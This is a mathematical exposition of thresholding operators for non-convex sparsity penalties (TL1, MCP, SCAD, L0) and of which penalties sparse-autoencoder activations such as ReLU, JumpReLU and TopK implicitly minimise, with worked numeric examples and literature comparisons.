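Zhang and Xin find the threshold by studying the sign of the objective's second derivative and then the roots of the cubic. The expression z/2 + λr(z)/z, whose minimum over positive z gives the threshold for any penalty, gets there faster. For TL1 it is

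z/2 + λ(a + 1)/(a + z).

Its derivative vanishes where (a + z)² = 2λ(a + 1), that is, at

ρ = √(2λ(a + 1)) − a.

Whether ρ is positive depends on how λ compares with a²/(2(a + 1)).

If λ ≤ a²/(2(a + 1)), then ρ is zero or negative and the expression rises for all z > 0. Its lowest value is the limit at z = 0, so the threshold is

θ = λ(a + 1)/a,

and the operator is continuous. The threshold is the penalty's slope at zero times λ, as it is for L1.

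If λ > a²/(2(a + 1)), then ρ is the jump height, and putting it back into the expression gives

θ = √(2λ(a + 1)) − a/2.

The jump height is a/2 less than the threshold, so inputs just above the threshold shrink by a/2 regardless of λ. At the dividing value of λ, both formulas give θ = a/2, so the operator is continuous when the threshold is at most a/2 and jumps when it is larger.

With a = 1 and λ = 1, λ is above the dividing value of 1/4, so the operator jumps. The threshold is √4 − ½ = 1.5 and the jump height is √4 − 1 = 1. Half thresholding with λ = 1 has the same threshold and jump, because both penalties equal 1 at z = 1 and the tie test therefore gives the same numbers. The two operators differ for larger inputs. TL1 turns an input of 3 into 2.866, and half thresholding turns it into 2.695. For an input of 10, the shrinkage is 0.017 with TL1 and 0.159 with half thresholding, because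 the slope of TL1 falls off like 1/z² and that of the square root only like 1/√z.

Using the wrong threshold formula can cause large errors. With a = 1 and λ = 1, the correct threshold is 1.5, but the formula for the continuous regime gives 2, so code that always uses it will return zero for an input of 1.8. The correct output is 1.473, where the objective is 1.245, compared with 1.62 at zero. Code that returns the cubic's largest root without comparing objective values makes the opposite mistake. It gives a nonzero output for inputs between 1.381 and 1.5, where the correct output is zero.

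The parameter a has the units of an activation, whereas MCP's γ is dimensionless. If all activations double, doubling θ and leaving γ unchanged preserves MCP's behaviour. For TL1, a must double and λ must be multiplied by 4(a + 1)/(2a + 1), using the old value of a. For example, a = 1 and λ = 1 become a = 2 and λ = 8/3, which doubles the threshold from 1.5 to 3. A value of a that suits one layer of a language model may therefore put the operator in the other regime on a layer with larger activations.

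### A general test for continuity

The operator is continuous if the quadratic term outweighs the penalty's downward bend. Because the slope of ½(z − u)² rises at rate 1, this means that the slope of the penalty term falls more slowly than 1: for all 0 < s < t,

λr′(s) − λr′(t) < t − s.

Zhang proves that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for any penalty that has a finite slope at zero, has a continuous slope elsewhere and grows more slowly than z². The one-variable case shows why it is necessary. Each output of the operator is a minimum of the objective, and an objective cannot have a minimum where it curves downward, so the operator cannot output any value in such a region. But a continuous operator whose output starts at zero and grows without limit must produce every positive value, so the operator is discontinuous if the objective curves downward anywhere.

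| Penalty | Fastest fall in the slope of the penalty term | Operator is continuous when |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | always |
| MCP | 1/γ | γ > 1 |
| SCAD | 1/(κ − 1) | κ > 2 |
| TL1 | 2λ(a + 1)/a² | λ ≤ a²/(2(a + 1)) |
| Lp with 0 < p < 1 | infinite | never |

TL1 may lie exactly on the boundary because its slope falls at the critical rate only in the limit at zero, whereas MCP with γ = 1 keeps that rate over a whole interval. *Convex and non-convex regularization methods for spatial point processes intensity estimation* (2017) reports a matching result by Mazumder and colleagues, who found that the one-variable objective can be convex for SCAD and MCP but not for power penalties or some logarithmic ones. They needed convexity to ensure that coordinate descent converges to a stationary point.

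The test shows that any fixed non-convex penalty r produces a jump when λ is large enough, because λr then curves downward more sharply than the quadratic curves upward. This contradicts Zhang and Xin's claim that TL1 is unique in having an operator that can be either continuous or discontinuous. The jump is hard to see in MCP's usual notation because r changes shape along with θ. Woodworth and Chartrand instead fix the point μ = γθ at which the penalty levels off. In their notation, firm thresholding requires μ > λ, and raising λ past μ turns it into hard thresholding.

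In iterative algorithms, the operator after a gradient step uses the weight ηλ, so the continuity condition depends on the step size η. Takbiri gives MCP's operator in this form. When γ > η, its threshold is ηθ, its middle slope is 1/(1 − η/γ), and it is the identity from γθ on. A small step can therefore make each update continuous even when γ < 1, but it does not make the overall problem convex.

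Overlapping atoms make the convexity condition stricter for the overall problem. For unit-length atoms, Zhang's theorem replaces the quadratic's rate of 1 with the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of their inner products. For two atoms with cosine similarity c, this eigenvalue is 1 − |c|, so MCP keeps the two-feature problem convex only if γ > 1/(1 − |c|). This requires γ above 2 for a cosine of 0.5 and above 10 for a cosine of 0.9. When there are more atoms than dimensions, as in an SAE, the smallest eigenvalue for the full dictionary is zero, so no non-convex penalty meets the condition. Zhang instead requires convexity only within small sets of features. If the true code is sparse enough, the solution can then be unique among sparse codes even though the full problem has many local minima.

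### Shrinkage against stability

Operators are easiest to compare at a common threshold. The weights below set every threshold to 1, and the columns give the outputs for five inputs.

| Operator | λ | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Firm, γ = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| TL1, a = 2 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.08 | 1.71 | 3.88 |
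| TL1, a = 1 | 0.563 | 0 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 1.86 | 3.95 |
| Half | 0.544 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.80 | 3.86 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

For an input of 4, every operator except soft thresholding returns a value within 4 percent of the input. Their remaining differences are near the threshold. If noise moves an input from 0.95 to 1.05, the output changes by 0.05 under soft thresholding, 0.1 under firm thresholding, and 1.05 under hard thresholding. In an SAE with hard thresholding, this noise would switch a feature from absent to fully active.

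A continuous operator can still respond sharply to small changes in its input. TL1 with a = 2 is at the boundary between its regimes and has no jump, but its graph rises vertically from zero, and the output at 1.05 is already 0.28. The steepest slope is a better measure of stability, and it has a lower bound. If a continuous operator is zero at θ and returns its input unchanged at γθ, its output rises by γθ over a distance of (γ − 1)θ. Its average slope there is γ/(γ − 1), so its steepest slope is at least that large. Firm thresholding attains this bound because its middle segment is straight. Ending shrinkage at twice the threshold requires a steepest slope of at least 2, and ending it at 1.1 times the threshold requires at least 11.

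At the same threshold, firm thresholding with γ = 2 is more stable than TL1 with a = 2 and shrinks inputs of 2 and 4 less. TL1 shrinks an input of 1.5 less. TL1's advantage over MCP is smoothness, since its operator has no corner above the threshold and its penalty never becomes completely flat.

Zhang's simulations show this trade-off when variables are correlated. One experiment had 300 observations and 200 candidate variables, of which 30 had nonzero coefficients of size 3/8. Zhang repeated it 100 times for each setting of γ, with L1 as the limiting case.

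| γ | Runs with exactly the right variables | Lowest squared error of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 81% | 0.132 |
| 1.4 | 82% | 0.117 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.124 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.255 |
| ∞ (L1) | 0% | 0.394 |

The selection figures use one fixed penalty level of 0.188, and the error figures use the best level for each γ. Zhang attributes the results in the first column to whether the true coefficients exceed γθ, the point where shrinkage ends. Here γθ passes 3/8 almost exactly at γ = 2, and selection gets worse around there. Lowering γ from 1.4 to 1.01 brought no improvement and raised the average number of steps in Zhang's algorithm from 98 to 561. Less shrinkage helps only if the true coefficients are well above the threshold. When they were only 1/4, no setting of γ and the penalty level found the right variables in more than 11 percent of runs.

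Woodworth and Chartrand give an example in which continuity saved computation. They reconstructed a standard 256 × 256 test image from samples of its Fourier transform along radial lines. L1 needed 18 lines, while firm thresholding needed 6, the smallest number possible for that image, and took 337 iterations of ADMM. A smooth approximation of hard thresholding also worked with 6 lines but took 2,213 iterations. They describe this as an ideal case because the image had very few edges and the samples contained no noise.

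Real activations are noisier and less exactly sparse. Wen and colleagues conclude that a convex penalty may be preferable when the signal is only approximately sparse or the noise is strong, because the gain in accuracy is often too small to justify slower and less reliable algorithms. Takbiri's experiments, however, favour SCAD, a non-convex penalty, over L1. They recover two superimposed sparse signals, with 16 nonzero entries each, from noisy measurements passed through a saturating function. The error of L1 levelled off at about 0.15 however many measurements there were, which Takbiri attributes to shrinkage. SCAD began to recover the signals at roughly 200 to 250 measurements. It started from the L1 solution, a common way to keep a non-convex method out of poor local minima.

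### TL1, half and hard thresholding in compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the task of recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries, and it resembles sparse coding with a known dictionary. Zhang and Xin compared three iterative thresholding algorithms on this task, using the TL1, half and hard operators but not soft thresholding. They gave all three algorithms the true number of nonzero entries, k. The TL1 algorithm used k to reset λ at every iteration, so early in a run it often switched back and forth between the continuous and jumping regimes. Zhang and Xin started the algorithms from a rough L1 solution because TL1 could get stuck in local minima from random starting points.

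The first set of problems used random Gaussian matrices with 128 rows and 512 columns, values of k from 5 to 35, and increasing correlation between the columns. A run counted as a success if the relative error was below 0.001, and each success rate came from 50 random trials. TL1 did best at every correlation level, followed by half thresholding and then hard thresholding. With uncorrelated columns, TL1 recovered almost every signal, and half thresholding fell slightly behind only from k = 26 on.

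The second set used 100-by-1,500 matrices of sampled cosine waves, in which neighbouring columns are nearly parallel. The true nonzero entries were far enough apart to make recovery possible. TL1 again did best, by a wider margin. Hard thresholding overtook half thresholding, whose success rate stayed close to zero at the highest correlation. Adding a little noise did not change TL1's lead in either set.

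This is good evidence that the TL1 algorithm is robust to correlated columns, but weaker evidence about the TL1 penalty. Zhang and Xin first tried several values of a on Gaussian problems and kept the best one, a = 1, while half and hard thresholding have no such parameter to tune. TL1 thresholding also depended heavily on the rule for resetting λ, and did far worse when λ and a were fixed. The jump in the operator did no harm, at least on these noiseless problems. Among the fixed versions, the jumping operator beat the continuous one on Gaussian matrices, and an adaptive version restricted to the continuous regime was never better than the one that could use both.

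On the cosine matrices, a slower algorithm that minimises the same TL1 objective by solving a series of convex problems recovered more signals than TL1 thresholding did, so recovery depended on the solver as well as the penalty. Among the thresholding algorithms, those with simpler operators were faster. On easy Gaussian problems that all three solved, hard thresholding took 3 to 7 milliseconds, half thresholding 17 to 25 and TL1 thresholding 31 to 59. These algorithms could run for up to 3,000 iterations on each signal, whereas an SAE's encoder applies its activation function once.

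## Recovering the penalty from an activation function

The derivations above start from a penalty and end with an operator. SAE designers usually pick an activation function first, because it trains well, and consider later which penalty it minimises. Some activations correspond to exactly one penalty, some to infinitely many, and some to none.

As with MCP, write P(z) for the whole penalty term, weight included. An activation f is a proximal operator if some P exists such that, for every input u, the output f(u) minimises

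½(z − u)² + P(z).

P need not be convex or continuous, and it may be infinite at values that the code must never take.

### The characterisation theorem

Expanding the square gives

½(z − u)² + P(z) = ½u² − [uz − ½z² − P(z)].

Since ½u² does not involve z, minimising the left side means maximising the bracket. Call the maximum ψ(u). For each fixed z the bracket is a straight line in u with slope z, so ψ is the upper envelope of a family of lines, and any such envelope is convex. The line that touches the envelope at u has slope f(u). This makes f(u) a subgradient of ψ at u, meaning a slope s for which

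ψ(v) ≥ ψ(u) + s(v − u) for every v.

Where ψ is smooth, its derivative is the only subgradient. At a kink, the subgradients form an interval, and f jumps from one end of it to the other.

So every proximal operator consists of subgradients of a convex function. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *A Characterization of Proximity Operators*, proved the converse, so f is the proximal operator of some penalty if and only if there is a convex function ψ such that f(u) is a subgradient of ψ at every u. (ψ must also be lower semicontinuous, which every finite convex function on the line is.) To construct the penalty from ψ, we give each output f(u) the penalty u·f(u) − ½f(u)² − ψ(u), and give every value that f never outputs an infinite penalty. At input u, the proximal operator picks a y that maximizes u·y − ½y² minus the penalty on y. This quantity equals ψ(u) for y = f(u) and ψ(v) + f(v)(u − v)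 for any other output f(v). By the subgradient inequality, the second value is at most ψ(u), so f(u) is a maximizer.

If P(0) = 0, the objective equals ½u² when the output is zero, so the function ψ(u), called the convex potential, is how much lower the objective is at the best output.

With one variable, the theorem reduces to the condition that f is a proximal operator if and only if it is nondecreasing, which can be checked by looking at its graph. Suppose f decreased somewhere, so that u < v but f(u) > f(v). Swapping the two outputs would leave the total penalty unchanged and lower the total squared-error term by (f(u) − f(v))(v − u), so for any penalty, at least one of the original outputs was not a minimiser. Conversely, if f is nondecreasing, its integral is convex and serves as ψ.

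This is a weak requirement. The activation does not have to be continuous, return zero for small inputs or stay below its input. Gribonval and Nikolova's examples include quantisation, which maps whole intervals of inputs to single values. The simplest such function returns 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise. Its penalty on the value 1 is θ − ½, which is negative when θ is below one half. Another of their examples is soft thresholding multiplied by a constant C > 1. With threshold θ, its penalty is θ|z| − (1 − 1/C)z²/2, which goes to minus infinity as |z| grows. So an activation can be a proximal operator even if nobody would choose its penalty to encourage sparsity.

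### Steepness and convexity

Moreau had characterised the proximal operators of convex penalties decades earlier. They meet the same subgradient condition and are also non-expansive, which means that two outputs are never further apart than the two inputs:

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ |u − v|.

Where f is smooth and strictly increasing, the slope of the penalty at z = f(u) is the shrinkage, u − z. When z rises by a small amount, u rises by 1/f′(u) times as much, so the penalty's slope changes at the rate 1/f′(u) − 1. This rate is negative, and the penalty bends downward, exactly where the slope of f is greater than 1. A jump in f is the extreme case.

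A convex penalty therefore cannot give a thresholding operator that leaves large inputs unchanged, because the output would have to rise faster than the input after the threshold to equal it again.

Gribonval and Nikolova also measure how non-convex the penalty has to be. The activation never stretches distances by more than a factor L if and only if P(z) + (1 − 1/L)z²/2 is convex. For firm thresholding, L is γ/(γ − 1), so 1 − 1/L is 1/γ, the rate at which the slope of MCP falls. In *Characterizations of inexact proximal operators*, Lauga and Vaiter (2026) omit the factor of ½ on z² when they restate this result, and reverse the sign in the formula linking ψ to the minimum of the objective. The correct formula is ψ(u) = ½u² minus that minimum, up to a constant.

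### The recipe, worked for ReLU and JumpReLU

To recover the penalty from a nondecreasing f with f(0) = 0:

1. Integrate the activation from zero to get ψ(u).
2. Compute P(f(u)) = u·f(u) − ½f(u)² − ψ(u).
3. Rewrite the result in terms of the output z = f(u).

Take ReLU with a shift, f(u) = max(u − θ, 0). The integral ψ(u) is 0 up to θ and ½(u − θ)² above it. For an active output, z = u − θ, so u = z + θ and

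P(z) = (z + θ)z − ½z² − ½z² = θz.

This is the L1 penalty with weight θ. With θ = 1, an input of 3 gives an output of 2, and the formula gives a penalty of 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, which equals θ times the output. Plain ReLU is the case θ = 0, where every nonnegative value has zero penalty. In an SAE, the encoder's bias can supply the shift.

For JumpReLU, ψ(u) is again 0 up to θ. Above θ the activation returns u, so ψ(u) = ½(u² − θ²), and for every active value

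P(u) = u² − ½u² − ½(u² − θ²) = θ²/2.

For any input u above θ, the result is θ²/2. At θ = 1, for example, an input of 3 gives 9 − 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. JumpReLU's penalty is therefore a constant θ²/2 for each active unit, which is the L0 penalty with λ = θ²/2. This agrees with the hard threshold √(2λ) = θ.

Step 2 sets the penalty only at values that f outputs. The shifted ReLU outputs every nonnegative number, but JumpReLU never outputs a value between 0 and θ.

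### What the activation leaves open

Consider a value z inside JumpReLU's image gap. Its penalty must be high enough that z never beats the correct output. For an input u ≤ θ the correct output is zero, so we need

½(z − u)² + P(z) ≥ ½u², which means P(z) ≥ uz − ½z².

The requirement is strictest at u = θ. Inputs above θ, where the correct output is u itself, lead to the same bound as u approaches θ. Therefore any penalty that equals θ²/2 for active values and satisfies

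P(z) ≥ θz − z²/2 for 0 < z < θ

gives JumpReLU. The L0 count satisfies it, since θ²/2 exceeds the bound by ½(θ − z)². MCP with γ = 1 equals the bound exactly.

*Thresholding-based Iterative Selection Procedures for Model Selection and Shrinkage* (She, 2008) lists these two penalties and a third, due to Fan, which equals θ|z| for |z| < θ and θ²/2 for |z| ≥ θ. This third penalty rises almost to θ² and then drops to θ²/2, so an implied penalty need not increase with |z|. *An Iterative Algorithm for Fitting Nonconvex Penalized Generalized Linear Models* (She, 2009) gives the general rule that the smallest penalty plus any nonnegative function that is zero at the operator's outputs yields the same operator. MCP with γ below 1 also belongs to this family if its initial slope is θ/√γ. The table shows four members for θ = 1.

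| Penalty | z = 0.25 | z = 0.5 | z = 0.75 | z ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, γ = 1 (the lower bound) | 0.219 | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.5 |
| MCP, γ = ½, initial slope √2 | 0.291 | 0.457 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L0 count, λ = ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fan's penalty | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A penalty below the bound changes the operator. For example, suppose the penalty rises linearly from 0 at z = 0 to ½ at z = 1 and is constant afterwards. It has the right value at every active output, but it is only 0.25 at z = 0.5. For an input of 0.9, the objective is 0.405 at z = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.325 at z = 0.4. The output is therefore 0.4, which is inside the gap where the original operator has no outputs.

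The penalties in the table have different sets of minimisers only when u = θ. There, the L0 count has two minimisers, 0 and θ, while the lower bound also has every point between them. *A proximal average for prox-bounded functions* (2019) proves the general result that the set of minimisers for the smallest penalty, known as the proximal hull, is the convex hull of the original set.

The choice of penalty does not affect the one-variable operator. It can matter when a training loss evaluates the penalty inside the gap, where L0 is flat and MCP has slope θ − z. It does not matter in She's iterative algorithm, which alternates a gradient step with the thresholding operator, because every iterate after the initial guess is an output of the operator, and the penalties all agree at those outputs. If no singular value of the dictionary exceeds 1, no step of the hard thresholding version increases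 the objective, whichever penalty in the family the objective uses.

The penalty for ReLU and JumpReLU must be infinite on negative values, because both functions return zero for every negative input. For the operator to return zero rather than a negative z at all these inputs, we need P(z) ≥ uz − ½z² for all u < 0. The right side goes to infinity as u goes to minus infinity, so no finite P(z) is large enough. The full penalty of the shifted ReLU is therefore θz for z ≥ 0 and infinite for z < 0, which is L1 plus the constraint that the code is nonnegative. If the inputs never fell below −10, a finite penalty of 10|z| − ½z² on negative values would be enough, which is 9.5 at z = −1.

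The range of inputs matters for active values too. When u covers the whole line, f determines the penalty at all of its outputs up to a single additive constant, even if there is a gap between outputs. Gribonval and Nikolova show with an example that this can fail when the set of inputs has a hole, because the penalty on one side of the hole can then shift relative to the other. For example, if JumpReLU has θ = 1 but no pre-activation ever lands between 0.9 and 1.1, any constant penalty on active values from 0.385 to 0.605 fits the outputs as well as 0.5 does. A finite data set always leaves a small range of possible penalties like this, but the range is negligible if many pre-activations land near the threshold.

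The proximal operator determines a convex penalty up to a constant, so convex penalties do not have the gap ambiguity. *Proximal determination of convex functions* (2020) proves that, under a mild condition, the norm of the operator's output is enough to determine the penalty up to a constant.

### Earlier constructions

Statisticians had a construction for thresholding rules before the general theorem. Antoniadis (2007), in *Wavelet methods in statistics*, considers functions that are odd, increasing and unbounded and that never exceed their input in size. Let r(t) be the largest input whose output is at most t, an inverse of f that also makes sense at jumps and flat stretches. Then

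P(z) = ∫₀ᶻ (r(t) − t) dt for z > 0.

The penalty at z is the integral of the shrinkage over outputs t from zero to z. For soft thresholding the shrinkage is always θ, so the penalty is θz. For hard thresholding r(t) is θ throughout the gap and t above it, so the penalty is θz − z²/2 up to θ and constant afterwards. Antoniadis's formula therefore produces the smallest implied penalty automatically, which is why it gives MCP with γ = 1 and not the L0 count. Inside the gap, the review gives the hard thresholding penalty as θ² − (θ − |z|)², which is twice the result of its own formula and matches the objective without the ½.

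Chartrand's construction, which Woodworth and Chartrand describe, starts from ψ instead. It computes

P(z) = max over u of [uz − ψ(u)] − ½z²,

where the first term is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of ψ. This is again the smallest implied penalty. Chartrand also showed which properties of the activation carry over to the penalty. If f is continuous, is zero up to a threshold, increases strictly after it and never exceeds its input, the penalty is continuous and strictly increasing in |z|. If the shrinkage also never grows with the input, the penalty is concave for z ≥ 0 and satisfies the triangle inequality.

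The practical attraction is that one can design the operator and ignore the penalty. Woodworth and Chartrand do so with p-shrinkage,

f(u) = max(u − θ^(2−p)·u^(p−1), 0) for u > 0,

which is soft thresholding at p = 1 and approaches hard thresholding as p goes to minus infinity. Its penalty often has no closed form, though the recipe can still tabulate it numerically. In their image-reconstruction example, p = −½ needed 9 radial lines of samples, half as many as L1 but more than firm thresholding.

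At p = 0 the formula becomes u − θ²/u, an older rule called the nonnegative garrote, and here the recipe works by hand. Above the threshold ψ(u) = ½(u² − θ²) − θ²·ln(u/θ), and step 2 gives

P = θ²/2 − θ⁴/(2u²) + θ²·ln(u/θ), with u = (z + √(z² + 4θ²))/2.

With θ = 1, an input of 2 gives an output of 1.5, which has a penalty of 1.07. For large outputs z, the penalty grows logarithmically, more slowly than any positive power of z, but unlike MCP it does not level off.

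Ghulyani and Arigovindan (2023), in *Non-convex regularization based on shrinkage penalty function*, used p-shrinkage in this way to reconstruct MRI images, applying it to the singular values of each pixel's matrix of second derivatives. They obtained sharper images than with convex penalties and proved a convergence result without writing out a formula for the penalty. Their printed operator has the exponent 1 − p instead of p − 1, which would make the shrinkage grow with the input for p below 1.

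### Several variables, and TopK

The one-variable test applies to each entry separately when each output depends only on its own input, but being nondecreasing is not enough when entries interact. For a continuously differentiable activation f on an open convex set, such as the whole space, Gribonval and Nikolova's theorem implies that f is a proximal operator if and only if its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ, is symmetric and positive semi-definite at every input. Positive semi-definiteness generalises "nondecreasing": a small step in the input never moves the output against that step. Both properties arise because f is the gradient of the convex function ψ, so its Jacobian is ψ's matrix of second derivatives.

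Symmetry is the more restrictive part in practice. It requires feature j to affect feature i exactly as strongly as i affects j. For example, the activation f(u) = (u₁, u₂ − ½u₁) has no penalty, because u₁ affects the second output but u₂ does not affect the first. If the first output also subtracts half of u₂, the Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues ½ and 3/2, and a penalty exists.

The Jacobian test is not sufficient for activations with jumps, because it does not check the jumps themselves. For example, the one-variable function that returns u for u < 1 and u − 1 for u ≥ 1 has slope 1 on both pieces, but it jumps downward at 1 and so fails the monotonicity test. TopK passes the Jacobian test wherever there are no ties, since its Jacobian there is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, but it can jump at ties, so we need the convex potential itself.

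Let S be any set of k features and define

ψ_S(u) = ½ Σ max(uᵢ, 0)², summed over i in S.

Each ψ_S is convex, so the largest of them is convex too. At a given u, the largest is the one whose S contains the k largest positive entries, or all of them if there are fewer than k. Hence

ψ(u) = half the sum of squares of the k largest positive entries of u.

The gradient of the maximising ψ_S keeps those entries and sets the rest to zero, which is what TopK does. It is also a subgradient of ψ at u, because ψ is at least ψ_S everywhere and equals it at u. If several sets tie, each gives a valid output. So TopK is a proximal operator, as Zhu and colleagues found by solving the penalised problem directly.

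The recipe now gives the penalty. For any output z = TopK(u), the product u·z equals ‖z‖², because each entry of z is either the matching entry of u or zero. Therefore

P(z) = ‖z‖² − ½‖z‖² − ½‖z‖² = 0.

Every nonnegative code with at most k nonzero entries has zero penalty. For u = (3, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5) and k = 1, ψ is 4.5, the part of ½‖u‖² that the single active feature removes.

The usual choice for codes with more than k nonzero entries is an infinite penalty, which turns P into a hard limit on the L0 count. The activation does not force this choice. With k = 1, the smallest implied penalty for nonnegative codes is

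P(z) = Σ zᵢzⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j.

Adding this penalty to the squared error gives ½(Σzᵢ)² − Σuᵢzᵢ plus a constant. For any fixed total Σzᵢ, this is lowest when the whole total is on the feature with the largest uᵢ, so only one feature stays active. The limit of one feature therefore comes from competition between features, since the penalty includes the product of the strengths of each pair of active features. For larger k, the smallest penalty is also finite on nonnegative codes. With k = 2, it is 0.75 for the code (1, 1, 1).

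No convex penalty gives TopK. The proximal operator of a convex penalty never increases the distance between two inputs, but TopK can increase it greatly when entries are nearly tied. With k = 1, the inputs (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 2) are 0.14 apart, while their outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are 2.83 apart.

### Activations that no penalty explains

Language models commonly use two smooth relatives of ReLU in their own layers, SiLU and GELU:

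SiLU(u) = u/(1 + e^(−u))

GELU(u) = u·Φ(u), with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

SiLU and GELU both dip below zero for negative inputs and return towards zero as the input becomes more negative. As the input increases, SiLU decreases until it reaches its minimum of −0.278 at −1.28, and GELU decreases until it reaches its minimum of −0.170 at −0.75. SiLU sends −5 to −0.033 and −1.28 to −0.278, and swapping these two outputs would lower the combined squared-error term by 0.91 without changing the total penalty. The swap argument holds for every P, so neither function is the proximal operator of any penalty. SiLU would be a proximal operator if its inputs stayed above −1.28, where it is increasing. Trainable rational activations, which are ratios of polynomials with learned coefficients, need not be monotone either.

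An activation that fails the test can still be close to a proximal operator. SiLU differs from ReLU, which is a proximal operator, by at most 0.278, and GELU differs from it by at most 0.170. Lauga and Vaiter study which properties of a proximal operator remain when a bounded error is added to it. The outputs stay close to the original ones, but an iterative algorithm that uses the perturbed operator may have no fixed point to converge to. For example, the identity is the proximal operator of a constant penalty, and adding a nonzero constant to it moves every point.

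With several variables an activation can fail even though each output increases with its own input. Group shrinkage divides the features into separate groups and scales each group down together:

fᵢ(u) = uᵢ·max(1 − λ/‖u_G‖, 0) for every i in group G.

Group shrinkage is the proximal operator of λ times the sum of the groups' norms. In audio processing, researchers wanted the shrinkage of each coefficient to depend on its own neighbours, so they replaced the group G with overlapping windows, one around each i. Kowalski and colleagues wrote that such operators had no direct link to a convex problem, and Varoquaux and colleagues wrote that windowed group shrinkage was not the proximal operator of any known penalty. This left open whether a non-convex penalty could be found.

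Gribonval and Nikolova proved that no such penalty exists whenever two windows overlap without being identical. For example, suppose three consecutive entries have the windows {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3}, with λ = 1 and u = (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first window has norm 0.71, which is below the threshold, so f₁ is zero and stays zero if u₂ changes slightly. The second has norm 1.22, so f₂ is active, and it grows with u₁ at a rate of 0.14. The Jacobian is therefore not symmetric, because ∂f₁/∂u₂ is 0 and ∂f₂/∂u₁ is 0.14. The same problem arises for any SAE activation function in which active features make it easier for their neighbours to activate through overlapping windows of this kind.

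## Reading ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders as thresholding operators

The tests above determine which penalty an activation function's output minimises for a given input u. An SAE's encoder also has to compute u from the model's activation vector x. The encoder as a whole resembles sparse coding only if u is what a sparse coding algorithm would pass to its thresholding operator. Zhu and colleagues (October 2025, ICLR 2026) show that this holds for one step of a standard algorithm when learned weights replace the dictionary's own.

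### The encoder as one step of an algorithm

With D and b fixed, sparse coding means minimising ½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λR(z). The proximal gradient method does this iteratively. Each iteration takes a step of size η down the gradient of the squared error and then applies the proximal operator:

z_new = prox_ηλR(z − ηDᵀ(Dz + b − x)).

Starting from z = 0 with η = 1, the first iteration gives

z = prox_λR(Dᵀx − Dᵀb).

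This is already an encoder: a linear map, a constant and a fixed nonlinear function. Zhu and colleagues then replace Dᵀ with a trainable matrix W and −Dᵀb with a trainable bias:

z = prox_λR(Wx + b_enc).

They justify the replacement by noting that one step only approximates the best code and that trained weights can approximate it better than the dictionary's own weights.

Expanding the squared error shows what a single step ignores:

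½‖x − b − Dz‖² = ½‖x − b‖² − zᵀDᵀ(x − b) + ½zᵀDᵀDz.

The matrix DᵀD holds the inner products between atoms. Replacing it with the identity turns the right-hand side into ½‖z − Dᵀ(x − b)‖² plus a constant. The first iteration minimises this simplified objective, so it can fail when the atoms are correlated.

A step size of 1 is also larger than the usual convergence theory allows. An iteration is guaranteed not to raise the objective if η is at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. With M unit-length atoms in n dimensions, the eigenvalues add up to M and at most n of them are nonzero, so L is at least M/n. Zhu and colleagues train SAEs with 16 atoms per dimension, so the guarantee requires η ≤ 1/16. W can include a smaller η as a scaling factor, but the weight inside the proximal operator is then ηλ. The λ inferred from a trained encoder's threshold may therefore differ from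 the λ of the sparse coding problem.

The idea of training the steps of a sparse coding algorithm goes back to *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010). Gregor and LeCun wanted L1 codes fast enough for real-time recognition, so they trained a network to predict them. They report that one version, modelled on a coordinate descent algorithm, needed a tenth of that algorithm's computation for the same approximation error. According to LeCun's NYU research page, they copied the structure of the proximal gradient method because a linear map followed by a sigmoid generally failed to predict sparse codes. The Nuit Blanche blog post *Learning Deep ℓ0 Encoders* (2015) covers a later network in this line with its own activation function, HELU.

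TopK had a similar interpretation from the start. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) compare their encoder to an algorithm that alternates between picking the k largest entries of z + Dᵀ(x − Dz) and refitting their values by least squares. Starting from z = 0, the algorithm first picks the k largest entries of Dᵀx, as does a TopK encoder with W = Dᵀ. They prove that this first pick is correct if k times the largest cosine between two atoms is at most half the ratio of the weakest true strength to the strongest. For 32 equally strong features, this condition requires every cosine between two atoms to be at most 1/64.

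### The three correspondences

Zhu and colleagues match each activation to a penalty that is infinite for negative codes. For a one-variable penalty that never decreases with |z|, adding this constraint gives a one-sided operator equal to the symmetric one applied to max(u, 0). If u is negative, every positive z has a larger error than z = 0 and at least as large a penalty, so the output is zero. If u is positive, the constraint changes nothing, because the unconstrained solution already lies between 0 and u.

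**Shifted ReLU comes from L1.** The symmetric operator is soft thresholding, so the one-sided version is max(u − λ, 0).

The symmetric thresholding operator for the L0 penalty is hard thresholding, and its one-sided version is JumpReLU with θ = √(2λ). Other penalties give the same operator, because the penalty is not unique between 0 and θ, where the operator has no outputs.

**TopK is the thresholding operator for a limit of k nonzero entries.** The penalty is zero for nonnegative codes with at most k nonzero entries and infinite for all others. Multiplying the penalty by λ doesn't change it, so the operator returns the allowed code nearest to the input u. Keeping a positive entry uᵢ instead of setting it to zero lowers half the squared error by ½uᵢ², so the operator keeps the k largest positive entries.

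TopK needs its ReLU to be the proximal operator of a penalty, even though Gao and colleagues found that training curves with and without it were indistinguishable, because the k largest entries are almost always positive. Makhzani and Frey's original version has no ReLU, so with k = 1 it sends (−2.1, −2) to (0, −2) and (−1.9, −2) to (−1.9, 0). Raising the first input by 0.2 lowers the first output by 1.9. Raising one input of a proximal operator, with the others fixed, never lowers the corresponding output, so this version is not the proximal operator of any penalty.

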